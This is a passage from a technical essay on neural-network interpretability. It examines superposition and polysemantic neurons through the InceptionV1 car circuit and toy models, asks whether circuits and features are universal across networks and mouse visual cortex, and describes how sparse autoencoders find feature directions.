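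To the researchers' surprise, the next layer, mixed4d, did not have another pure car detector. The car neuron instead fed into a number of neurons that seemed mainly to do other things, particularly detect dogs. The researchers interpreted these neurons as jointly carrying the car feature, although none of them stood for cars.

Olah and colleagues concluded that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate". Training has no intentions, but the mixing was avoidable, because the network already had a neuron for cars alone before it mixed cars with dogs. Training produced the mixture anyway, which suggests that the mixture is useful.

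"Zoom In" suggests that spreading the car feature over dog neurons leaves more neurons free for important tasks. This works as long as cars and dogs don't appear together, because a later layer can then distinguish them. The explanation fits ImageNet, which has many categories for dog breeds but only around ten for kinds of car. Mixed4d has 528 neurons, 16 more than mixed4c, so any shortage would have to come from the larger number of things that deeper layers detect, not from a narrower layer.

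The inference also depends on judging that cars and dogs have nothing in common. Clean features feed into broader neurons throughout the network. For example, left-facing and right-facing dog heads both feed into the pose-invariant dog head neuron, and nobody takes this as a sign that the network is short of neurons.

Many connections in InceptionV1 pass through a narrow intermediate step, and for these "Zoom In" shows the product of the weights into and out of that step. Olah and colleagues note that this ignores one ReLU. A positive weight from the car neuron to a dog neuron is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that cars activate the dog neuron.

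### Three features in two neurons

A small example shows how sharing could work. Suppose that two neurons, with activations n₁ and n₂, have to represent two breeds of dog, A and B, as well as cars. Each breed activates one neuron, and a car activates both:

- dog A: (1, 0)
- dog B: (0, 1)
- car: (1, 1)

Three neurons in the next layer can then read out the features:

- car = ReLU(n₁ + n₂ − 1)
- dog A = ReLU(n₁ − n₂)
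- dog B = ReLU(n₂ − n₁)

| In the image | n₁ | n₂ | Car readout | Dog A readout | Dog B readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car and dog A | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Dogs A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The readouts are correct whenever the image contains only one of the three. But two dogs together produce exactly the same activations as a car, so the next layer detects a car and no dogs. No readout of these activations could distinguish the two cases.

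A car with dog A causes less trouble because the network still detects both, although the car readout is twice as high as it should be. So in this arrangement the two breeds must not appear together, whereas Olah and colleagues were concerned about cars appearing with dogs. Which features must not appear together depends on how they share the neurons. In a convolutional network, this restriction applies only within one neuron's field of view, not across the whole photograph.

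The readout needs the ReLU and the constant of −1 because the car's activations are the sum of the two dogs' activations, so any plain weighted sum that gives zero for both dogs also gives zero for the car. But the threshold causes errors when activations vary in strength. If dog A activates its neuron at 2, the car readout is wrongly 1, and if a faint car activates both neurons at 0.5, the readout is wrongly 0. Real activations vary continuously, so a network would need an arrangement that tolerates this variation better.

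### Almost orthogonal directions

With only two neurons, the car direction is 45 degrees from each dog direction. Larger layers have more room. Olah and colleagues point out in a footnote that an n-dimensional space can hold only n orthogonal vectors (vectors at right angles to each other), but exponentially many almost orthogonal ones. If two features' vectors are only almost orthogonal, reading one feature picks up a little of the other.

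In a space with 528 dimensions, as in mixed4d, at most 528 directions can all be at right angles to each other. If the angle between any two directions can instead range from about 73 to 107 degrees (a dot product between −0.3 and 0.3), a standard probability argument shows that more than 140,000 directions fit. Doubling the number of dimensions squares this lower bound, to about 20 billion.

The small overlaps add up, however. Two random directions in 528 dimensions typically have a dot product with a magnitude of about 0.04. Ten other features active at full strength typically shift a readout by a total of about 0.14, and 200 shift it by about 0.6, which is large enough to be mistaken for a real feature. A layer can therefore store a huge number of features this way only if few of them are active at once. The calculation also allows directions with negative weights, but activations after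 a ReLU are never negative, so there is room for fewer features.

The footnote explains why superposition is possible in a large layer. It is not evidence that training makes use of the extra room.

### How "superposition" changed its meaning

"Zoom In" introduces the word "superposition" before the car circuit, in its passage on polysemantic neurons. It says that these neurons seem to result from superposition, in which "a circuit spreads a feature across many neurons". It then uses the car circuit to define the term. Olah and colleagues also list superposition among their circuit motifs, which are patterns that recur across circuits, but the car circuit is the only example they show.

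This was the first use of the word in research on circuits, but other fields already used it. In physics, superposition means adding waves or quantum states. Connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, used the word for storing many memories in the same weights. In 1991 the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that this kind of superposition was what made a representation "distributed".

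A closer forerunner is a paper on word senses, first released in 2016, in which Sanjeev Arora and colleagues found that the vector for an ambiguous word, such as "tie", is approximately a weighted sum of vectors for its separate senses. They called this linear superposition and recovered the senses by looking for a few directions that add up to each word's vector.

Elhage and colleagues use "superposition" in the later sense, to mean having more features than dimensions. This differs from spreading a feature over neurons that mainly do other things. The earlier two-neuron layer, with features along (1, 1) and (1, −1), used both neurons for each feature but had no more features than dimensions. Conversely, a single number that is positive for cats and negative for cars stores two features in one dimension without spreading either. The later definition also applies to word vectors.

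Under the later definition, the car circuit would be weak evidence of superposition even if the original reading were correct, because mixed4d would have to represent more than 528 features and the circuit concerns only a few of them.

Superposition is also different from polysemanticity. Polysemanticity is something researchers observe in a neuron, and superposition is one possible explanation for it. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. The reverse isn't true, as the layer with features along (1, 1) and (1, −1) shows. Another example is a network that multiplies two numbers by using the identity

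x × y = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

Suppose a network represents only two quantities, x and y, with one neuron that responds to x + y and another that responds to x − y. Both neurons would look polysemantic to someone who expected one neuron for each quantity.

### What the toy models demonstrated

Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, to their knowledge, no one had previously "unambiguously demonstrated" superposition of features in a neural network, so they evidently did not count the car circuit. Their paper aimed to demonstrate superposition in small networks with known features.

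Each network takes in a list x of n feature values, compresses it into a shorter list h of m numbers, and then tries to reconstruct the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here W is a table of weights, Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of constants. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, with larger penalties for errors on more important features.

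The results for five features in two dimensions depended on sparsity:

| Chance that a feature is zero | What the network learned |
|---|---|
| 0% | The two most important features at right angles, with the other three left out |
| 80% | Four features, arranged as two pairs of opposites |
| 90% | All five features, arranged as a pentagon |

The same general pattern appeared with 20 features in five dimensions and with 80 features in 20 dimensions. As sparsity increased, the less important features began to share dimensions first. Without the final ReLU, a network kept only the most important features, one per dimension, no matter how sparse the features were.

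The pairs of opposites show why sparsity matters. Let h = a − b, where a and b are two equally important features. The readouts are ReLU(h) for a and ReLU(−h) for b. If only one feature is active, the network reconstructs it exactly. If both are active, each readout falls short by the smaller of the two values. Let p be the probability that a feature is active, and suppose that the two are independent. The average squared error is then

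p² / 3

The network could instead use the whole dimension for a and always guess the average value of b. The average squared error would then be

p/3 − p²/4

Sharing gives a larger error if both features are always active (0.33, compared with 0.08 without sharing), but a much smaller one if each is active 10% of the time (0.003, compared with 0.031). The errors are equal when each feature is active 4/7 of the time, or about 57%.

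The pentagon has a failure like the one with two dogs. Neighboring features are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.31, so adding a constant of −0.31 removes the interference when only one feature is active. But if two features that aren't neighbors are both fully active, the readouts miss both and wrongly detect the feature between them. If each of the five features is zero 90% of the time, two or more are active in only about 8% of inputs, so the network can tolerate some mistakes of this kind.

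These experiments prove that ordinary training can produce superposition in the later sense, but they don't show how common it is, because Elhage and colleagues chose data with more features than dimensions and set the sparsity themselves. Nobody knows how many features would be useful to InceptionV1, or how often they occur together. Training also penalizes the toy networks for every small reconstruction error, while an image classifier only has to give the correct category the highest score. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks.

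The main toy model also differs from the car circuit because the compressed numbers in h do not pass through a ReLU. The model therefore only stores features and recovers them later, while the neurons in mixed4d also have to compute something. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compute in superposition, but only on the very simple task of finding absolute values.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) studied a more demanding case in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. Their network receives m features, each present or absent, and must compute for every pair whether both are present. With 100 features, there are 4,950 pairs. They constructed a layer that does this approximately, using a number of neurons that grows only about as fast as m^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. Superposition can therefore help with computation as well as storage, at least in principle,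 though the construction doesn't show that training would find suitable weights.

### Polysemantic neurons by accident

In *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2023), Victor Lecomte and colleagues argued that polysemantic neurons can also form when a network has more than enough neurons to give each feature its own. They call this incidental polysemanticity.

Training starts from random weights, so some neuron responds slightly more to a given feature than the others. If training pushes each feature onto a single neuron, this small advantage grows until only that neuron represents the feature. The same neuron can start with the advantage for two unrelated features and end up representing both. Lecomte and colleagues found that a penalty on the total size of the activations can cause this, and so can noise in the neurons.

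Such collisions can be fairly common. If 100 features each picked one of 528 neurons at random, about nine pairs of features would share a neuron on average, even though more than 400 neurons would be unused. Lecomte and colleagues present their explanation as an addition to superposition, and both could apply to the same network.

In the car circuit, the pure car neuron in mixed4c suggests that the later mixing was avoidable. It is weaker evidence that the mixing was useful, because training may leave an accidental overlap in place if removing it would barely reduce the error.

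The two explanations predict different results when researchers change the size of a layer. If a shortage of neurons causes the mixing, a wider mixed4d should have a separate car neuron. Accidental mixing should also become rarer in a wider layer, but some should remain even when neurons are plentiful. Researchers could also train the same network several times, starting from different random weights. If the mixing is accidental, cars should be paired with different things each time, so finding them paired with dogs every time would require another explanation.

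### The circuit as a detector of pose

Cammarata and Olah found the circuit in 2019 and thought the network was placing the car feature in a "high-dimensional hiding place", from which later neurons could read it out. In October 2026 Cammarata withdrew this interpretation, writing that "nothing reads that combination" and describing the circuit as ordinary generalization and composition.

According to 高, the supposed dog neurons respond to left-right symmetrical objects that face the camera squarely, such as a dog looking into the lens or a car seen from the front. As with the cat-and-car neuron, the many dogs in ImageNet reportedly skewed the feature visualizations, which made the neurons look like dog detectors.

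According to 高, Cammarata's team used automated AI agents to trace the circuit and switch off parts of it. The car signal passes through the pose neurons to later circuits for classifying cars and for classifying dogs. On this account, the network combines the car feature with pose information, and the feature doesn't need to be hidden.

The three-in-two example shows how similar the two readings can look. Suppose that n₁ now responds to anything facing the camera and n₂ to any vehicle:

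| Activations | Meaning if the features are in superposition | Meaning if the neurons detect pose and vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Dog A | A dog facing the camera |
| (0, 1) | Dog B | A car seen from the side |
| (1, 1) | A car | A car facing the camera |

The numbers are the same, but ReLU(n₁ + n₂ − 1) now detects a car that faces the camera. This is ordinary composition, because each neuron has one meaning and the later neuron combines them. The same kind of false positive still occurs, since a dog facing the camera next to a car seen from the side also gives (1, 1). Activations for dogs and cars alone therefore can't show which reading is correct.

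Other images could test whether these neurons detect pose. If they do, they should respond to the front of a bus or an owl's face, but much less to a dog in profile or a car from the side. The pose interpretation also has to account for the input from the mixed4c car neuron, which detects windows above wheels, since wheels are usually easier to see from the side than from the front. If the car neuron responds equally well to both views, it is a strange source of information about pose, although it could still contribute alongside other neurons that detect symmetry.

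Cammarata's claim that nothing reads the combination can only mean that no later neuron recovers the car feature from the particular group of neurons that Olah and colleagues described. Each module of InceptionV1 receives only the output of the module before it, so information about cars cannot bypass mixed4d. The network goes on to recognize cars, so later layers must get that information from some of mixed4d's neurons. They might use neurons for wheels, windows or vehicles in general instead of that group.

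Researchers could test this by removing the car-related activity from the supposed dog neurons while leaving the rest of mixed4d unchanged. If the network were using these neurons to store the car feature, it should become much worse at recognizing cars from any angle. Researchers could also add the activity that a car normally causes in these neurons while the network processes a photograph without a car, and see whether later car neurons respond. The pose reading is plausible, but "Zoom In" reports that the team switched off parts of the circuit without reporting how much this affected car recognition.

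Cammarata also never saw a second circuit of this kind and knows of none that has been published. A full example would have a pure feature in one layer, the same feature spread over neurons for unrelated things in the next, and a later neuron that recovers it. The original example was incomplete too, because Olah and colleagues described how a later layer could recover a feature but did not identify a neuron that did so.

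A motif is supposed to recur, so the lack of a second example is a serious problem for calling superposition one. It is weaker evidence that no other such circuits exist, because tracing circuits by hand takes a long time and many researchers moved on to sparse autoencoders, which are designed to find features in superposition rather than to trace how a pure feature becomes mixed.

### Whether superposition survives without the car circuit

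Cammarata concludes more broadly that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, partly because networks with less room seem to learn broader concepts instead of unrelated mixtures. Even if this is correct, superposition could still occur in other networks, and Neel Nanda maintains that it is real. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Cammarata has accepted that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

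Language models give some reason to agree with Nanda. Llama 3.1 8B has a separate vector for each of about 128,000 words and word pieces, but each vector has only 4,096 numbers. If the identity of each word or word piece counts as a feature, the model has far more features than dimensions. Researchers have also recovered single concepts quite cleanly from groups of polysemantic neurons in language models. This shows that the information is present, but the model itself may never use it.

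Superposition may also occur in only some parts of a model. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer reads from a shared list of numbers called the residual stream and adds its results back. The neurons are in separate blocks called MLPs. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a typical transformer that is near full capacity, but not in its MLP neurons.

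Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. The residual stream also needs compression much more than the neurons do. The last argument is that a method that splits a model's weights into separate parts found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there were neurons. This evidence is only suggestive, because the count depends on the method dividing the weights correctly. Shone and Dunlap's results also support Linsefors's view. They found that a language-model neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

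InceptionV1 has no residual stream, and the closest equivalent is the narrow step inside many of its modules, where the network reduces a layer's output to fewer channels before a larger convolution. If a shortage of space causes superposition in this network, these channels are a more natural place to look for it than the full output of mixed4d. The essay's diagrams cannot show what happens in these channels because they multiply together the weights leading into and out of them.

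## The claims about circuits and universality

The claims about circuits and universality both depend on the claim about features. "Zoom In" defines a circuit as a set of features and the weights between them, so researchers who misidentify a feature will also misread the weights on either side of it. Researchers also need to know what a feature is before they can tell whether two networks share it.

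Unit 409 of mixed4b shows the difficulty. In the slides for a 2020 conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah asked how we know that this neuron detects dog heads, and not just snouts or a kind of fur found only on heads. Suppose it has a positive weight to a later neuron for whole dogs. The network is assembling a dog from its parts if the first neuron detects heads, but may only be matching textures if it detects fur, and the weight would be the same either way. Olah favored the dog head because the feature visualization showed a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as they are on a head.

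According to the slides, Olah's team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", but around 80% of the neurons in the early layers. Accounts of early-layer circuits therefore have a much firmer basis than accounts of circuits for dogs or cars.

### The curve circuit

The curve detectors in mixed3b take much of their input from simpler curve detectors in mixed3a. When an earlier and a later neuron respond most to the same orientation, the grid of weights between them has strong positive weights along a curve and small negative or zero weights around it. The later neuron therefore responds most when the earlier one detects short pieces of curve all along a longer one. If the two orientations differ slightly, the weights are often stronger at the end of the curve where the orientations match more closely. If the earlier detector faces the opposite way, it inhibits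 the later one all along the curve.

This inhibition could explain a difference between the two layers. According to *Curve detectors*, those in mixed3a also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, which the article calls "echoes", and those in mixed3b do not. Suppose that an early detector for upward curves outputs 1 for an upward curve and 0.3 for a downward one, and that an early detector for downward curves does the reverse. A later neuron with weights of 1 and −1 then receives

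- from an upward curve: 1 − 0.3 = 0.7
- from a downward curve: 0.3 − 1 = −0.7

ReLU replaces the second total with zero, and the echo disappears.

The whole pattern of weights rotates with the orientation of the later neuron. Olah and colleagues call this equivariance, and it means someone who understands one curve detector largely understands the others. The philosopher Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, describes how the team traced the circuit back to the pixels. Simple edge detectors called Gabor filters feed into rough line detectors, which feed into detectors for lines and early curves, which feed into the full curve detectors.

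### The dog head circuit

The circuit for dog heads spans four layers and is the essay's main evidence that weights also make sense deeper in the network. A simplified version shows what its two mirrored, mutually inhibiting pathways achieve. Let L and R be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head at one place in the image:

- left pathway = ReLU(L − R)
- right pathway = ReLU(R − L)
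- dog head = left pathway + right pathway

| Evidence in the image | L | R | Dog head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-facing head | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right-facing head | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal evidence for both | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Because of the last row, Olah and colleagues say the circuit has some properties of an exclusive "or", which is true when exactly one of two things is true. A network could have used something much cruder, such as a neuron that responds to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. They were somewhat surprised that training produced the more sophisticated solution.

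The positions of the weights also fit this reading. Neurons for a head with a neck respond to the head only on the correct side of the neck. In the final step, the area where a head excites the later neuron extends in a different direction for each pathway, so the snouts end up in the same place.

But detectors for parts of a head also connect to the later dog head neurons without going through either pathway. The weights alone do not show how much the network relies on the pathways, so it is especially useful here to apply the test that Olah and colleagues propose, which is to predict what an edit will change. Olah's slides report that InceptionV1 misclassified animals facing right after the team removed the detector for right-facing heads with necks.

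This prediction could easily have failed, and it concerns the network's final answer, unlike the arguments about curve detectors. However, the slides give no error rates and no results for animals facing left. If errors on those animals rose just as much, the edit shows only that removing a useful neuron does damage. Olah and colleagues planned a full article on this circuit, with further tests of this kind, but the Circuits thread ended without one.

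### The missing ReLU

As with the car circuit, Olah and colleagues drew many of these connections by multiplying the weights into and out of a narrow step, which ignores the ReLU in between. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) justify skipping this step on the grounds that its channels are often polysemantic. This is sensible in practice, but it weakens the support for the first claim, since the diagrams are clean partly because they leave out the units that are hardest to interpret.

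Leaving out a ReLU can also hide a connection completely. In the simplified dog head circuit, L excites the left pathway with a weight of 1 and inhibits the right pathway with a weight of −1, and both pathways excite the dog head neuron with a weight of 1. Multiplying out gives

(1 × 1) + (−1 × 1) = 0

which suggests that evidence for a left-facing head has no effect. In fact, it can switch the dog head neuron on. *Visualizing Weights* reports a real case in mixed3b, where unit 345 detects boundaries between fine detail and smooth areas, whichever side the detail is on. Neurons two layers back strongly influence it, but their effects cancel out when researchers multiply the weights.

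Cancellation is less of a worry for the curve circuit, because cancellation tends to erase patterns and the curve grids show a strong one. The many small weights are a gap in the accounts of both circuits, and *Visualizing Weights* says that nobody knows how much of the explanation depends on them.

### Writing the weights by hand

The most thorough way to edit a circuit is to write all of it, as Olah's team did for the curve circuit. They wrote a small Python program that set around 50,000 weights in an empty network, covering hundreds of neurons over five layers. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) then used drawn curves to compare these artificial curve detectors with the ones in InceptionV1. The artificial neurons responded approximately like the natural ones across a range of sizes and orientations.

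Rabiza compares this with how researchers in other sciences rebuild a mechanism from its parts to check that they have identified the parts correctly, and concludes that the team's account accurately reflects how the circuit is organized. The evidence supports the account's main outline. But the artificial detectors performed less well than the originals on varied colors and textures, so the account left out something that the trained weights do. Drawn curves are also the easiest test for neurons that people designed to detect curves.

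### The evidence for universality in 2020

Most researchers accept that the first layer of any image network learns Gabor filters. Olah and colleagues ask why later layers should be different. If those layers also have meaningful features, it would be natural for the same features to form in many networks and to connect in the same ways.

"Zoom In" describes its only evidence for universality as "anecdotal". The essay shows two kinds of neuron, curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, in four networks: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. The team had also seen a few low-level features in networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes, and in plain convolutional networks they trained themselves. Both kinds of neuron come from early layers, and the essay leaves open whether they are "the exception or the rule". It does not compare any circuit across networks.

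The later article *Curve Detectors* reports that "combing", a slight preference for short lines at right angles to the curve, occurs in many models, including ones trained on Places365. Such an odd shared detail suggests that these neurons are closely related and don't merely respond to the same pictures. Combing may still come from the training photographs, since wheels have spokes and clocks have marks around the rim. The article also suggests that it could be a side effect of how networks build curve detectors, which would make it a small piece of evidence for shared circuits.

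Olah and colleagues consider the earlier findings of highly correlated neurons inconclusive, because detectors for fur and for dog bodies could be highly correlated too. Suppose that 120 of 1,000 photographs show dogs and only 10 others show fur. A neuron on for every dog and a neuron on for all fur would have a correlation of about 0.96. Olah and colleagues want researchers to first establish what a feature is in each network, then show that the same weights connect the same features over several layers.

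Distill introduced *Curve detectors* as the first of three articles on these neurons, and the third was to compare models. It never appeared.

Olah and colleagues write that the failure of the universality claim, unlike that of the other two, would not be completely fatal to research on circuits. A circuit found in InceptionV1 would still explain InceptionV1 even if it existed nowhere else. But the failure would change which research is worthwhile. If universality were true in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look up most of what they found in a new network. If it were mostly false, they would have to choose a few socially important models and hope that companies stopped replacing them every year. "Zoom In" also allows for intermediate cases, in which some lessons carry over from one network to another.

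*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) warns that a circuit in a model trained on data about a disease is not a reliable account of the disease unless the circuit reappears when researchers retrain the model from other random starting weights. "Zoom In" does not mention this problem.

### High-low frequency detectors and the mouse brain

Some neuroscientists told Olah and colleagues that high-low frequency detectors might also exist in brains. "Zoom In" says that predicting a feature from artificial networks and then finding it in biology would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality.

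In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) came close to such a finding. They showed mice 5,100 photographs while recording thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. They then trained an artificial network to predict each neuron's responses, and used it to generate, for each neuron, 20 images that differed as much as possible but should all excite the neuron strongly. The next day, they showed these images to the same mice.

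Many neurons divided their part of the visual field in two. They responded when one side contained a fixed pattern and the other contained any piece of a particular texture. In about three quarters of neurons, the texture side responded best to finer detail. Ding and colleagues write that this closely parallels high-low frequency detectors, and suggest that both help find object boundaries.

An artificial network generated the images, so they may be biased toward the features that such networks tend to learn. The recordings reduce much of this concern. The generated images produced about 75% of the response to each neuron's best image, not far below the predicted 85%, and a predictive network with a different design led to similar images. The evidence about boundaries is more indirect, because it came from the model's predicted responses and not from recordings in mice. In that test, 99.1%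 of neurons preferred images containing a boundary.

This is probably the best result so far for the essay's version of universality, because researchers described the feature in artificial networks first. But it doesn't confirm a prediction. Ding and colleagues set out to map whatever variation the neurons tolerate, not to look for high-low frequency detectors, and the essay's description doesn't include the division into a fixed side and a flexible side. The similarity is also in what the neurons respond to, which is little evidence of whether similar circuits produce the responses.

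### Neurons that recur in language models

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues tested universality in language models under the most favorable conditions they could. They compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights. For each neuron in one model, they found the most closely correlated neuron in each of the others over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). They then subtracted the correlation they got after randomly rotating the other model's neurons. They counted a neuron as universal if the average difference was above 0.5.

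Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT2-medium, just over 1%, passed the test for universality. The share was similar in Pythia-160M, another small language model, and about 4% in GPT2-small. Most of the universal neurons had a clear meaning. For example, some responded to a single letter, and others to a comma just before the current word.

Gurnee and colleagues took the low share as further evidence that individual neurons are the wrong unit for most of what a network does. It is weaker evidence against shared features, because the test finds no match if one model represents a feature with a single neuron and the other spreads the same feature over ten. The cutoff of 0.5 is also arbitrary, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. The test can also count two different features as a match if they usually occur together, which is the problem with correlations that Olah and colleagues described.

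The few neurons that recur across models seem to matter. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training and found that these neurons appear early. Over 80% were still universal at the next stage examined, and silencing them made the models' predictions significantly worse.

### Shared content, different circuits

The largest recent comparison of image networks, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026), supports part of the third claim. The study measured how similar the activations of each of 162 models were for every pair of 22,248 photographs, broke these similarities down into 50 dimensions per model, and scored how consistently each dimension recurred in the other models.

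Scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, whereas repeating the analysis on a single model typically gave 0.84. People could make no sense of 78% of the least universal dimensions but only 4% of the most universal ones. The most universal dimensions mostly grouped photographs by what they showed, such as animals or food. Models with more universal dimensions also better predicted activity in a visual area of macaque brains. Neither a model's design nor its training data, size or accuracy explained which dimensions were universal.

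These results link the first and third claims, since the dimensions that models share are mostly the ones that people can understand. But dimensions specific to one model contributed as much to its pattern of similarities as the universal ones did, so a periodic table of shared features would leave out much of any particular network. A dimension in this study is a way of grouping photographs, and two models could group photographs alike while using quite different directions and weights.

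*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reviews studies that suggest a broader convergence. Networks trained on different data, even some on images and others on text, develop similar representations, and the similarity grows as the networks become larger and more capable. The paper adds that this apparent convergence depends crucially on how researchers measure similarity. According to Mahner and colleagues, a model's width and depth can inflate some measures, and the similarity that remains without this inflation is mainly agreement about which inputs are most alike.

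The universality claim has held up less well for circuits than for features. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compared two models of computer code on two programming languages. Both models developed circuits for the same concepts, but in different layers, and the circuits built up differently from layer to layer. The paper concludes that universality is "a property of content, not of computational organisation". Two models are too few to establish this in general, but the result is direct evidence against the strong version of the claim, that circuits as well as features match across models.

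*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes a different revision, based on small language models. Under this proposal, networks trained from different random starting weights learn the same features, but the features' directions match only after a rotation of the whole space. This is plausible for the residual stream, because no ReLU or similar function acts separately on each of its numbers. It explains less about Gurnee and colleagues' results, since such a function does act on each of the neurons they compared. If the proposal is right, networks share the relative arrangement of their features, but a direction found in one network can't be interpreted in another without knowing the rotation between them.

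All these comparisons assume that researchers can reliably find the features of a single network. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this by training sparse autoencoders several times on the same activations, changing only the random starting weights. When autoencoders with about 131,000 latents were trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. Finding different features in two networks is poor evidence that the networks differ, because the features found in two runs on the same network can differ just as much.

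*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the disagreement is less damaging than it looks. The features that reappear across runs carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The others have little effect individually and respond mostly to rare details of spelling or form. In artificial data with known features, some of the unstable latents came from features that occupied several dimensions. Each run found the same small subspace but divided it into different directions, so the direction identified as the feature depended on the random seed.

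## Features learned by sparse autoencoders as the unit

Sparse autoencoders provide a rule for choosing directions, which "Zoom In" did not. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can store more features than they have neurons. Many researchers then concluded from the first claim in "Zoom In" that if neurons mix features, a second network could learn the directions that don't. A fixed rule also makes the claim easier to test.

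### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

Let **a** be the activation vector of a layer with n neurons. A sparse autoencoder has m latents, usually many more than n. Its encoder calculates an activation for each latent:

fᵢ = ReLU(**e**ᵢ · (**a** − **b**) + cᵢ)

Its decoder then tries to rebuild the layer's activations from the latents:

**â** = **b** + f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + … + fₘ**d**ₘ

Here **e**ᵢ and **d**ᵢ are lists of n weights, and **b** and cᵢ are constants. Training adjusts all of these to minimize, on average over many inputs,

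‖**a** − **â**‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which keeps most latents at zero for any one input, and λ sets its strength. Each **d**ᵢ has length 1, because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by making the activations tiny and the vectors long. A newer design, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents for each input.

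Each latent therefore has two directions in the essay's sense, **e**ᵢ for reading a feature and **d**ᵢ for storing it. Its activation fᵢ is a scalar function of the input, as the 2020 glossary requires. But the original network may never compute fᵢ, because the ReLU and the constant are part of the autoencoder.

The penalty matters because, with more latents than neurons, many different sums rebuild the same activations exactly. In the earlier example of two neurons shared by two dog breeds and cars, the activations (1, 1) could come from a car or from two dogs. An autoencoder with a latent for each of the three has two ways to rebuild them:

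- both dog latents at 1, with a penalty of 2λ
- the car latent at √2, with a penalty of 1.41λ

Training favors the car latent. This is the right choice if the two breeds rarely appear together, but the penalty would be the same if they often did.

### The first large demonstration

Olah and colleagues had also hoped to train networks with no polysemantic neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains why their team at Anthropic gave up on this for language models. Suppose four equally common features never occur together, each predicts a different next word, and a model has a single on-off neuron. If the neuron responds to one feature, the model's average log loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it responds to two, the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training would therefore favor a polysemantic neuron even without superposition.

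"Towards Monosemanticity" (2023) trained sparse autoencoders on a small language model with one layer of 512 neurons. Its main dictionary, or set of learned directions, had 4,096 latents. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the text on which the latent was active. No single neuron tracked Arabic script in this way. Forcing the latent to a high value made the model produce Arabic text. A member of the research team, rating latents and neurons without knowing which were which, found the latents much easier to interpret.

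When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model lost 21% of the benefit it got from the layer. With an autoencoder of 131,072 latents, it lost 5.5%. They remained "agnostic" about whether models really consist of features or features are just a convenient description.

### The return to InceptionV1

The method came back to the essay's own network in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024), a workshop paper. Gorton trained autoencoders on five early layers, using ten positions from each ImageNet training image. Most positions show background and produce small activations, so the sampling favored positions with large ones. In mixed3a and mixed3b, Gorton saved computing power by using only one of the parallel convolution branches:

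| Layer | Part used | Latents per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | Whole layer | 2 |
| conv2d1 | Whole layer | 4 |
| conv2d2 | Whole layer | 4 |
| mixed3a | 3 × 3 branch | 8 |
| mixed3b | 5 × 5 branch | 8 |

The latents included some clear detectors with no matching neuron. In conv2d1, for example, one latent responded to a brightness gradient. The neuron that contributed most to it, unit 44, was one the OpenAI team had been unable to categorize. The autoencoder broke this neuron down into latents for color contrast, complex line patterns and brightness gradients at several orientations.

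The known curve detector neurons in mixed3b leave gaps in the orientations they cover. Gorton repeated the earlier study's test on sparse autoencoder latents, using drawn curves of varying orientation and radius. The main result is that some latents closely matched the known neurons, and others responded to orientations in the gaps. This is stronger evidence than a set of suggestive photographs, because the earlier study had established how a curve detector should respond.

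But a latent that fills a gap need not be a separate feature of the network. Suppose that two neighboring curve neurons respond to a curve at angle θ with strengths cos θ and cos(θ − 60°). Where both are active, their sum is

cos θ + cos(θ − 60°) = 1.73 cos(θ − 30°)

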